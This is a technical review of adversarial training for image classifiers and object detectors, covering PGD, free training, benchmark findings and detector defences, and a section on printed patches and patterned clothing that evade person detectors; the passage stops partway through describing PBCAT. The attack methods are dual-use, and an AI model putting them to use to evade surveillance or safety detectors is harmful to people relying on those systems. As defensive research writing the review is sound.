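# Adversarial training for object detection, segmentation, LiDAR, speech and malware classifiers

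## How adversarial training works and what image classification taught

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. An attacker can often make a model fail by altering its input very slightly. In an image, changing each pixel by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, can turn a correct label into a wrong one. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly produces such altered inputs and trains the model to give the right answer on them. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which assign one label to each picture, and most of the evidence about it still comes from there. They have since applied it to object detectors, speech recognisers, malware filters and other systems.

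An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a model give a wrong output. These limits are part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants and can change. In the usual threat model for images, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, wants any wrong label, and can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by up to eight levels. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit because it restricts the largest single change. The usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Models are scored on clean accuracy, measured on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy,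 measured on adversarial examples made from those images.

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from y. The change to the image is δ, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, which for images means every δ with no entry larger than ε. E is the average over the data. Read from the inside out, the formula describes finding the allowed change that raises the loss most for each image, averaging those losses, and choosing the weights that make the average as small as possible. If the loss stays small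 even at the worst δ, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. Nobody can try every δ, so in practice the guarantee is only as good as the search for the worst one, which is called the inner attack.

Mądry and colleagues searched for adversarial images with projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, returns any pixel that has left the budget to its edge (the projection), and repeats. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, takes one step of the full size ε. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the runs ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. Based on this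 experiment, they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### One training step on two pixels

Suppose an "image" has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values between 0 and 1, and a model computes the score 10·x₁ − 8·x₂ − 1.5. A positive score means "cat". The image (0.50, 0.40) shows a cat and scores 0.30, so the model is right by a small margin. The standard logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.55. The budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.02.

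Lowering the first pixel and raising the second both reduce the score, so the first attack step gives (0.48, 0.42). The score is now −0.06, and the predicted label is already wrong. A second step would reach (0.46, 0.44), but that is 0.04 away from the original, so the projection moves it back to (0.47, 0.43). The score there is −0.24 and the loss is 0.82.

The developer then computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, not the original, and updates the weights with an ordinary descent step. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two weights change from 10 and −8 to about 10.13 and −7.88, and the constant changes from −1.5 to −1.22. The attacked image now scores 0.15, so the model classifies it correctly again. The next training step begins with a new attack against the updated weights.

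In real training, PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and each training step uses a batch of many images. Most of the repair above came from raising the constant, which cannot keep rising once the batch also contains pictures that are not cats. Training then has to rely on changing the weights. The worst allowed change lowers the score by 0.03 × (10 + 8) = 0.54, so a model that relies on large weights of opposite sign is fragile. The harmful direction never changes in this toy model, so a single FGSM step would have found the same point. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the pixels change, so several small steps find damage that one large step misses.

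### What it costs, and the "free" variant

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, roughly the same work as an ordinary training step. A k-step attack followed by the weight update therefore takes about k + 1 times the gradient computation of ordinary training. The measured increase is slightly smaller because an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) recorded 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 with a seven-step attack, a factor of about seven. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training iteration with the common ten-step attack at nine times that of a regular one.

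Shafahi and colleagues proposed a way to avoid most of the extra computation in PGD training. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, but PGD training computes them separately. In the "free" variant, the developer runs a batch forward with its current perturbation, then uses one backward pass to update the weights to reduce the loss and the perturbation to increase it, clipping the perturbation to the budget. The developer repeats this m times on each batch so that the perturbation can grow strong, and divides the number of passes over the data by m to keep the total work constant. Each new batch starts from the last perturbation.

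| Training on CIFAR-10 (Shafahi and colleagues) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

At m = 8, free adversarial training matches PGD training on robustness in about a seventh of the time, with clean accuracy a little over one point lower. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues used four GPUs for two days to train a network with 40% accuracy under PGD, where earlier groups had used 53 to 128 GPUs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses the method for all its adversarially trained models.

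Training on single-step attacks takes even less compute. *Fast is better than free* (2020) revived this approach after others had dismissed it. It can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but loses its resistance to PGD. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for measuring how well newer methods overcome this failure.

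### Six findings from image classification

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is one of two shared tools behind most of the figures below. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that the scores of many defences that had looked reliable then dropped sharply. AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, a third (FAB) searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Because Square Attack is included, a defence that merely hides its gradients is unlikely to inflate its score, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out.

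The other tool is *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It covers only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at prediction time. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest of the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models dates from 2024, so even a new citation of the leaderboard describes models that are about two years old.

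1. Weak attacks overstate robustness. Carlini and Wagner broke ten defences in a single paper in 2017, and a year later, with Athalye, they described a recurring cause in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The cause is gradient masking: the gradients point nowhere useful, so the attack stalls although adversarial examples lie close by. It still happens. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, took a defence that kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Plain PGD with 500 steps brought it to 54.0%. Attacking a copy in which a simple average replaced one awkward component, and transferring the result, brought it to 32.6%, and further adaptive work to about 11%. (Their own first version had a bug that allowed changes ten times too large, so attacks need checking too.) The defence relies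 on randomness, which the leaderboard's rules exclude. For ordinary adversarially trained networks the choice between strong attacks matters much less: Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four ImageNet models whose accuracy falls by only 1.6 to 4.3 points when AutoAttack replaces 100-step PGD. Testing practice remains uneven, though. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, still found mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets in published evaluations.

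2. Adversarial training has outlasted most other empirical defences. The first strong evidence was again the 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, whose attacks PGD-based training was among the few to withstand. By 2025 the count of peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective stood at over thirty, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*. Zhang and colleagues put it more bluntly: empirical defences all end up broken, except those based on adversarial training. (Methods that come with a mathematical guarantee are a separate family.) Survival does not make every reported score exact. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work that traces inflated results for TRADES, a popular variant which balances clean and adversarial loss, to masking that certain training settings bring on.

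3. It lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the trade-off is inherent, and Hongyang Zhang and colleagues analysed it in the same year. Bunzel has now measured it across the leaderboard, by comparing each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. The mean loss is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both under ℓ∞ limits, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The last figure is shaky, since most of its baselines are near matches; exact matches alone give 14.0. Only two models beat their baseline, each by about 0.4 points.

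4. Robust accuracy stays well below clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017, for a network with about 87% clean accuracy. Bunzel's 2026 table has a model called MeanSparse in first place with 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust. The leaderboard's own documentation gives that model 73.1% and ranks one by Bartoldson and colleagues above it, at 73.7%. Either way the gap is close to 20 points, on pictures that ordinary networks classify almost perfectly. The best of the ImageNet models in Reznik and colleagues' comparison, a Swin-L, reaches 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust at half the budget. Part of the gap on CIFAR-10 may be impossible to close. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people also managed only about 90% on images attacked at 8/255, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer looked like what their labels said.

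5. It gains from more data and larger models. Mądry and colleagues showed the need for larger networks in 2017. Carmon and colleagues gave early evidence on data in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), with a model that scores 59.5% on the leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted scaling laws for adversarial training, then used them to plan a model trained on 300 million synthetic images, which got to about 74%. The same laws predict a plateau near 90%. Reaching human-level robustness would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they translate into some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs. In the 2026 figures from Reznik and colleagues, AutoAttack accuracy rises from 42.2% for a network of 44.5 million parameters to 62.3% for one of 196.5 million, though the smallest network also had a shorter training schedule. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in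 *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found size more useful than data across 36 vision models: ten times the parameters cut attack success by 13.4% on average, and ten times the data by 3.2%. Their models span many kinds of training and their attacks were noise, masks, image corruptions and the like, so this is evidence about scale in general more than about adversarial training.

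6. Robustness to one kind of change transfers poorly to others. Croce and colleagues illustrate this with heavy fog on CIFAR-10 pictures. An ordinary network keeps 74.4% accuracy, while three adversarially trained ones manage between 22.0% and 38.8%. They credit *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* with noticing the effect first, and add that adversarial training does help on average over all the corruptions in that test set. The worst case is much bleaker. *Auto-ART* reports that when Dai and colleagues tried nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models, the worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Zimmerli and colleagues found in 2025 that adversarial fine-tuning helped a standard network with structural changes to a picture and did nothing for changes of colour. Nor does resistance to small pixel changes bring a network's categories into line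 with people's. Reznik and colleagues generated images to split pairs of robust classifiers, then ran 17 other robust models on them. Those models agreed with human viewers 67.3% of the time; the viewers agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Much of this set-up has to change outside image classification. A classifier gives one answer per picture, and an attack either flips it or fails. A detector gives dozens of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and a speech recogniser produces a whole sentence. The inner attack therefore needs a choice of which outputs to damage, and training against one choice can leave the others exposed. Many vision systems also start from a backbone, a feature extractor pre-trained on image classification, so robustness can be introduced there as well. The tasks also use different metrics, such as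 average precision and word error rate, and a point lost on one is not comparable to a point lost on another. The largest difference is in S, the set of allowed changes. A limit of eight brightness levels doesn't describe a printed patch on a jacket or extra points in a laser scan, and a malware author can make only changes that leave the program able to run. The projection step, which is simple clipping for pixels, may be the hardest part of an attack on a program file.

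## Object detectors and small pixel changes

An object detector's backbone passes its features to smaller modules called heads, which turn them into class scores and box coordinates for many candidate positions. In most designs, a clean-up step then deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one.

Work on robust detectors began with the usual threat model for image classifiers, in which an attacker changes every pixel slightly. This requires access to the digital image. Researchers generally consider such changes infeasible in the physical world, as *PBCAT* (2025) points out, and study printed patches for physical attacks.

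Nearly all the evidence comes from two datasets. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, 16,551 training images and 4,952 test images. MS-COCO is harder, with 80 classes, 118,287 training images and 5,000 test images. The usual score is AP50, which is average precision from 0 to 100, counting a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. Below, "clean" means AP50 on unaltered images unless otherwise stated.

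### Two losses that pull apart

A detector's training loss adds up two kinds of error over all K objects in the picture:

L = Σᵢ l_cls(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + Σᵢ l_reg(b̂ᵢ, bᵢ)

Object i has true class yᵢ and true box bᵢ, and hats mark the detector's outputs. The classification term l_cls is usually cross-entropy, and the regression term l_reg measures how far the predicted box coordinates are from the true ones.

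PGD can increase this sum just as it increases a classifier's single loss, but the sum can rise while one of its parts falls. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one level adds 3 to the classification loss and subtracts 2 from the box loss. An attack on the sum brightens the pixel for a net gain of 1, even though this makes the boxes more accurate. An attack on the box loss alone would darken the pixel instead.

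Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, looked for this conflict in SSD, a fast detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass. They computed the gradients of the classification and box losses with respect to every pixel and found that the gradients differed in size and often in direction. But because both heads depend on the same backbone, a one-step attack on classification also made the boxes worse, and an attack on the boxes also caused wrong labels.

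Their training method, MTD, keeps the two losses separate during the inner attack. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the budget.
2. Take one step of size ε that raises the classification loss, and save the resulting image.
3. From the same starting point, take one step of size ε that raises the box loss, and save that image too.
4. Compute the total loss on both images and keep the one with the higher value.
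5. Update the weights on the image kept.

On PASCAL VOC with a perturbation budget of 8/255, an attack on the classification loss cut a standard SSD's score from 72.1 to 1.5 points. The MTD-trained detector scored 48.0 on clean images and 29.1 under that attack. Training against the plain sum of the classification and box losses, the most direct transfer of the method from classifiers, gave only 38.7 clean and 18.3 under attack. Training against the box loss alone gave 51.9 and 23.7. Oddly, the detector trained against the box loss alone was the weakest of the four against box attacks, with 26.5 points, while the one trained against the classification loss alone did best, with 32.2.

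MTD's large advantage over the plain sum is a little puzzling. Both of its candidate images lie inside the budget, so an exact search for the highest total loss would find an image whose loss is at least as high as either candidate's. The benefit must therefore come from the one-step search being inexact, or from something else in how the detectors were trained.

### Balancing objects and classes

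Summing the loss over objects causes a different problem, which Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) try to fix in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*. One object's loss can grow without limit, so the attack may keep increasing the loss on an object that the detector already gets wrong and ignore the others. A class with many objects in the picture can also outweigh the other classes.

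Their method, CWAT, caps each object's classification loss and box loss at 6. It then averages within each class before averaging across the C classes in the picture:

L′ = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σⱼ [ l_cls(j) + l_reg(j) ]

Here n_c is the number of candidate boxes matched to objects of class c. If a picture has eight chairs and one dog, with one matched box for each, a plain average gives the dog a ninth of the weight, and the class-wise average gives it half. To save time, Chen and colleagues used "free" adversarial training with four repeats per batch. They computed the perturbation from the class-wise loss and updated the model's weights with the ordinary detection loss.

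CWAT's gains over MTD were small. Under a ten-step attack on the classification loss, CWAT scored 22.4 on PASCAL VOC, against 22.1 for MTD, and 14.2 on COCO, against 13.0. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on VOC to its images, few of which contain many classes to balance. They had to rebuild MTD because no official code was available, and their version scored well below the 29.1 that Zhang and Wang had reported, even though Chen and colleagues' attack used half as many steps.

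### RobustDet and the promise of robustness at little cost

Both methods lost 25 to 30 points of clean AP50 on PASCAL VOC. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, attributed this drop to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from adversarial ones. When they trained an MTD-trained detector for a few more steps on adversarial images, the loss rose on most clean images. Extra steps on clean images also raised the loss on most adversarial images. In the early layers, the gradients from clean and adversarial images sometimes pointed in opposite directions.

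Their solution, RobustDet (called AARD in some later papers), uses different weights for different images. A small network called the adversarial image discriminator computes M probabilities, π₁ to π_M, from the image. Each modified convolution layer stores M sets of weights, θ₁ to θ_M, and processes its input with the weighted sum Σ πᵢθᵢ. During training, an extra loss pushes the discriminator's outputs for clean and adversarial images apart. An optional module trains the features so that a decoder can rebuild the clean image from them.

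RobustDet's reported results were far better than those of earlier methods. It scored 75.4 on clean VOC images, 2.1 points below an undefended SSD, and 41.5 under the classification attack. With the reconstruction module, it reached 45.9 under attack. Dong and colleagues added the extra loss to guard against an attacker fooling the discriminator into choosing the wrong weights. Without that loss, the score under attack fell by 4.2 points.

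### The re-evaluation

Li, Chen and Hu (2023; journal version 2025) tested all three methods under one protocol in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. They used PASCAL VOC, a budget of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps of 2/255 each.

The attack's strength depended heavily on its step length. Earlier evaluations had used steps as long as the whole budget. Starting from the unaltered image, such an attack can only change a pixel value by −8, 0 or +8 levels, so it cannot try the values in between. Li and colleagues tried four step lengths, from a tenth of the budget to all of it, and a quarter of the budget did the most damage. They attacked the classification loss, the box loss and the class-weighted loss from CWAT, each time using the gradient through the entire detector. They left out AutoAttack, which is slow on detectors and contains attacks designed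 only for classifiers, so a stronger test may exist.

| Training on PASCAL VOC (Li and colleagues) | SSD, clean | SSD, classification attack | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial, plain detection loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
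| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | – | – |

When Li and colleagues ran RobustDet's released code and weights at the original budget, changing only the attack's step length, its score fell from the reported 41.5 to 0.7, below that of the undefended SSD. They found that the discriminator recognised only large perturbations, so an attack made of several small updates got past it. Dong and colleagues had found steady scores against attacks of up to 20 steps, but adding steps does little to strengthen an attack when each step is too long.

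*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still ranks RobustDet above MTD and CWAT on both clean and adversarial images, based on the original evaluation.

MTD and CWAT provide real robustness, but hardly more than the plain detection loss does. The differences in the table are about one point or less, and some favor the plain loss. The 11-point advantage that Zhang and Wang measured probably came largely from a weak baseline. They trained every detector from scratch, and their plain-loss version reached only 38.7 on clean images. Li and colleagues started adversarial training from a detector already trained on clean images, and their plain-loss version still scored 54.8 on them.

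Class labels are also much easier to attack than boxes. Detectors trained with MTD, CWAT or the plain loss scored roughly 38 to 40 points under an attack on the box loss, about twice their score under the classification attack.

### Starting from a robust backbone

None of the earlier methods started from an adversarially trained backbone. They usually took one pre-trained on clean images and introduced adversarial examples only when training the detector. Li and colleagues argued that an ordinary backbone has no robustness to pass on, and that adversarial training needs a lot of data, while detection datasets are much smaller than ImageNet.

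A robust backbone was not certain to help. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) had found that the accuracy and robustness classifiers gained from various kinds of data augmentation diminished when the classifiers were fine-tuned into detectors, so they moved the augmentation to the fine-tuning stage.

The recipe of Li and colleagues leaves the detector's structure alone:

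1. Start with a backbone that someone has already trained adversarially on ImageNet. They used a public ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues.
2. Fine-tune the whole detector with "free" adversarial training on the plain detection loss, repeating each batch four times.
3. Use the AdamW optimiser, and give the backbone a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the network.

On PASCAL VOC this raised Faster R-CNN's precision both on clean images, from 58.5 to 69.7, and under the classification attack, from 19.0 to 32.2. An undefended detector still does better on clean images, scoring 80.4. SSD, which works on smaller images, improved less, from 20.7 to 25.2 under attack.

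The low backbone learning rate matters a great deal. With AdamW at the full rate, the same robust backbone scored only 54.2 on clean images and 21.2 under attack, almost the same as an ordinary one. Fine-tuning had evidently overwritten most of what the backbone had learned. Freezing the backbone gave 64.5 and 30.0, so adversarially training only the other modules, on top of fixed robust features, provides most of the benefit. The older SGD optimiser was less sensitive to the learning rate and still scored 29.0 under attack at the full rate.

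MTD still did not help with the recipe. On Faster R-CNN it scored 30.8, while CWAT and the plain loss both scored 32.2. On SSD, CWAT beat the plain loss by 2.5 points, the only sign in these tests that class weighting might help.

"Free" adversarial training worked about as well as full PGD training with a ten-step attack, and took much less time. It scored 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under attack, compared with 68.9 and 32.4 for full training. Li and colleagues say that full training needs "20×" the training time, but they also write "2×" for their own 24-epoch schedule, so the actual ratio may be nearer ten, which is about what you would expect with a ten-step attack. The number of repeats per batch made more difference. With two repeats instead of four, clean AP50 rose to 75.7 but the score under attack fell to 25.7.

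The recipe does move some of the computation to pre-training the backbone. Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet usually takes three to four times as long as ordinary pre-training, though a developer can avoid this by downloading a public model. When Li and colleagues instead started from an ordinary backbone and extended adversarial training on detection data, robustness levelled off far below what the recipe achieved. Doubling the recipe's own training schedule added 0.4 points on clean images but lost 1.0 point under attack.

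The reason the backbone matters so much is less certain. Li and colleagues suggest that small disturbances grow as they pass from layer to layer, so it is best to stop them early. They tested the idea on a ResNet-50 image classifier by adversarially training only one half at a time, with a budget of 4/255. Training the early half gave 38.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 9.9% for the later half. This fits the explanation, but the test used a classifier, not a detector.

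### Does the type of detector matter?

SSD dates from 2016, so results on it might not apply to newer designs. Li and colleagues therefore applied their recipe to three different kinds of detector on COCO, with a budget of 4/255. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them. FCOS predicts a box directly from each location in the feature map. DN-DETR is a detection transformer, which uses attention to produce a set of boxes and needs no step to remove duplicates. The team also tried a newer backbone, ConvNeXt-T, which is about the same size as ResNet-50 but more robust on ImageNet, with 48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50.

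| AP50 on COCO, clean / classification attack (Li and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2 / 0.1 | 60.9 / 1.4 | 61.9 / 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 44.8 / 18.4 |
| Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 49.1 / 27.7 |
| Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 / 32.4 | 53.8 / 31.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

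With the same robust backbone, the three detectors score within 2.5 points of each other under this attack. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T adds 4.3 to 6.9 points. Pre-training quality also matters. Faster R-CNN scored 29.8 points instead of 32.4 with a ConvNeXt-T that was pre-trained using a weaker adversarial training recipe and had 44.4% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

The detectors differ more under the class-weighted attack, where Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 scores 29.3 and FCOS scores 24.0. But an attacker would choose whichever attack works best on each detector, which narrows the range to between 24.0 and 27.4. The claim that the backbone matters more than the detector's other parts is therefore reasonably well supported.

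Li and colleagues applied this by adding layers to the backbone and shrinking the other modules. All three detectors gained about one point or slightly more under attack, without losing speed. The method also helped a panoptic segmentation network.

Small objects remain a serious weakness. COCO's stricter measure, AP, averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Under attack, the AP of Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50 falls from 15.0 to 5.6 on small objects and from 40.7 to 22.2 on large ones. All three detectors start with a lower AP on small objects and lose a larger share of it. Most of the errors that the attack adds are missed objects and boxes drawn around background.

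### Detection transformers

Attention alone does not protect a detector. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) attacked four undefended versions of DETR, the original detection transformer. On COCO, ten steps of PGD within a limit of 10/255 cut the ResNet-50 version from 42.0 AP to 9.5 or 7.0, depending on the step length. Even these scores probably overstate its robustness. Li and colleagues reduced an undefended DN-DETR from 41.4 AP to 0.1 using less than half that perturbation limit but 20 finer steps. The two models are not identical, but coarse steps had already produced misleading results in the evaluation of RobustDet.

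An attacker who cannot see the target's weights can still build adversarial images on a similar model and hope that they transfer. The two studies seem to disagree about what most affects transfer. Nazeri and colleagues found that PGD images made on one DETR version did 94% to 109% as much damage to the others, including those with a deeper backbone, but only 51% to 55% as much to Faster R-CNN. The type of detector therefore seemed to matter most. Li and colleagues found the opposite among adversarially trained detectors, where attacks transferred better between different detectors with the same backbone than between different backbones.

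Differences between the set-ups may explain this. The robust detectors of Li and colleagues started from identical backbone weights and changed them slowly, so they were much more alike than separately trained networks are. The two backbones in their study, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, are also less alike than the ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 in the DETR study.

### Limiting sensitivity by construction

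All the robust detectors so far learn their robustness from examples, which may leave them open to attacks that differ from those used in training. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) tried to build some robustness into the network by limiting its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change to its input. For a chain of layers, this constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, so the network cannot magnify a change if none of its layers can.

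LipSSD makes its convolution weights close to orthogonal at every training step, so that they neither amplify a signal nor weaken it much. It also replaces other operations that could distort distances. However, one pooling layer can still triple the size of a change, and there is no limit on how much the head that predicts box coordinates can amplify it, so the design offers no formal guarantee about the final boxes.

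LipSSD is less accurate than an ordinary SSD on clean images, scoring 56.6 on PASCAL VOC against 78.7. A looser version, SLipSSD, multiplies the outputs of the convolutions by a scaling factor, which raises the score to 65.1.

Lébé and colleagues measured their budget in a different norm, so their scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones. They used an ℓ2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A 300 × 300 colour image has 270,000 values, so an attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 5 evenly changes each value by about 2.5 brightness levels. Changing every value by 8/255 would need an ℓ2 budget of about 16. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 5 could instead switch 25 values from fully dark to fully bright, which an 8/255 limit forbids.

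They then combined SLipSSD with MTD training and tested it at a budget of 5. They did not use the attacks in the lower rows of the table for training. DAG pushes the detector toward chosen wrong labels, and the three TOG attacks make it detect false objects, miss real ones, or mislabel them.

| AP50 on PASCAL VOC, ℓ2 budget 5 (Lébé and colleagues) | SSD with MTD | SLipSSD alone | SLipSSD with MTD |
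|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Classification loss (used in training) | 16.8 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Box loss (used in training) | 33.3 | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 15.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| TOG, false objects | 32.6 | 8.3 | 36.2 |
| TOG, vanishing objects | 33.1 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| TOG, wrong labels | 38.4 | 13.6 | 53.7 |

The combination does better on all four unseen attacks, by between 1.6 and 15.3 points, and slightly worse on the two attacks used in training. Lébé and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other, and the table supports this for defence against a varied set of attacks. But an attacker with full knowledge of the detector would pick the most effective attack, which reduces the ordinary SSD with MTD to 15.1 points and the combination to 13.2, so the sensitivity limit does not improve the worst case here. Most of the robustness also comes from adversarial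 training, since SLipSSD alone scores below 14 points under every attack.

The limit looks more useful on narrower tasks with weaker attacks. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes with three classes, SLipSSD without adversarial training scored 80.0 on clean images, against 79.8 for the ordinary SSD. Under the classification attack with a budget of 1, it scored 53.8, against 22.9 for SSD. Those images are 1,024 pixels on each side, so this budget, spread evenly, changes each value by less than a fifth of a brightness level. SLipSSD also kept its clean score on pictures of airport runways, but the same attack cut that score from 95.4 to 17.2.

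LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD but detects objects at the same speed. The larger obstacle is that its near-orthogonal layers cannot use existing pre-trained weights, so it cannot start from the kind of robust backbone that helped Li and colleagues most. Lébé and colleagues propose pre-training backbones with the sensitivity limit already in place. They left out detection transformers because nobody has found a satisfactory way to limit the sensitivity of self-attention.

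## Person and sign detectors facing printed patches and patterned clothing

Someone who wants to walk past a camera undetected cannot edit the pixels of its video, but can choose what to wear or carry. Research on physical attacks therefore uses a different set S of allowed changes. S allows pixels to take any value a printer can produce within a limited region, such as a printed square on the chest or a sticker on a stop sign, and leaves all other pixels unchanged. The attacker usually wants the detector to miss the object, and prepares one pattern in advance that has to work in every picture. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern over many random sizes, angles and lighting conditions.

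A single patch works best when it faces the camera. The printed shirts in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) hid new wearers in new places from the detector YOLOv2 in 59% of cases and from Faster R-CNN in 48%, around 10% less than in digital tests. Hu, Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) that when the wearer turns, the camera captures only a bent fragment of the patch. Their attack, AdvTexture, covers a whole garment with a pattern in which every local piece is meant to fool the detector by itself. The AdvCaT attack, from *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023), simulates a clothed body in three dimensions and restricts the pattern to one that looks like ordinary camouflage. The clothing in *AdvTiles* (2026)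 evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer, while AdvCaT's success varied widely with the angle.

Current detectors are still vulnerable. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, optimised a separate patch against each of eleven undefended models and tested the patches digitally. They counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size, so that occlusion alone would not count as a success. YOLO11s failed in 78% of these pictures, YOLO26s in 65% and the transformer RT-DETRv2 in 62%. Five small vision-language models, which return a box in response to a written request, failed in 9% to 58%.

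### Why training on faint changes need not help

A patch that changes a dark jacket pixel from 20 to 230 shifts it by 210 levels, more than fifty times the 4 levels allowed by a training budget of 4/255. Low loss on slightly altered images does not imply low loss on images changed this much.

Some robustness may still carry over, but the measured results are uneven, so a developer cannot count on it. *PBCAT* tested detectors trained with the robust-backbone recipe of Li and colleagues against attacks on person detection. This kind of training raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 0.2 to 30.5 against AdvTexture, a patterned-clothing attack, but lowered FCOS's from 53.9 to 29.9 against a printed patch. DN-DETR scored nearly zero against both of the clothing attacks tested.

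### How PBCAT makes its training images

PBCAT stands for patch-based composite adversarial training. It combines strong changes inside patches with faint changes across the whole image:

min over θ of E [ max over δₚ, δ_g of L(θ, x + M ⊙ δₚ + δ_g, y) ]

The mask M is 1 at the pixels that the patches may change and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch change δₚ may move a value by up to 64/255, and the global change δ_g by up to 4/255. L is the ordinary detection loss. Training starts from an adversarially pre-trained backbone, as in the recipe of Li and colleagues, and proceeds as follows:

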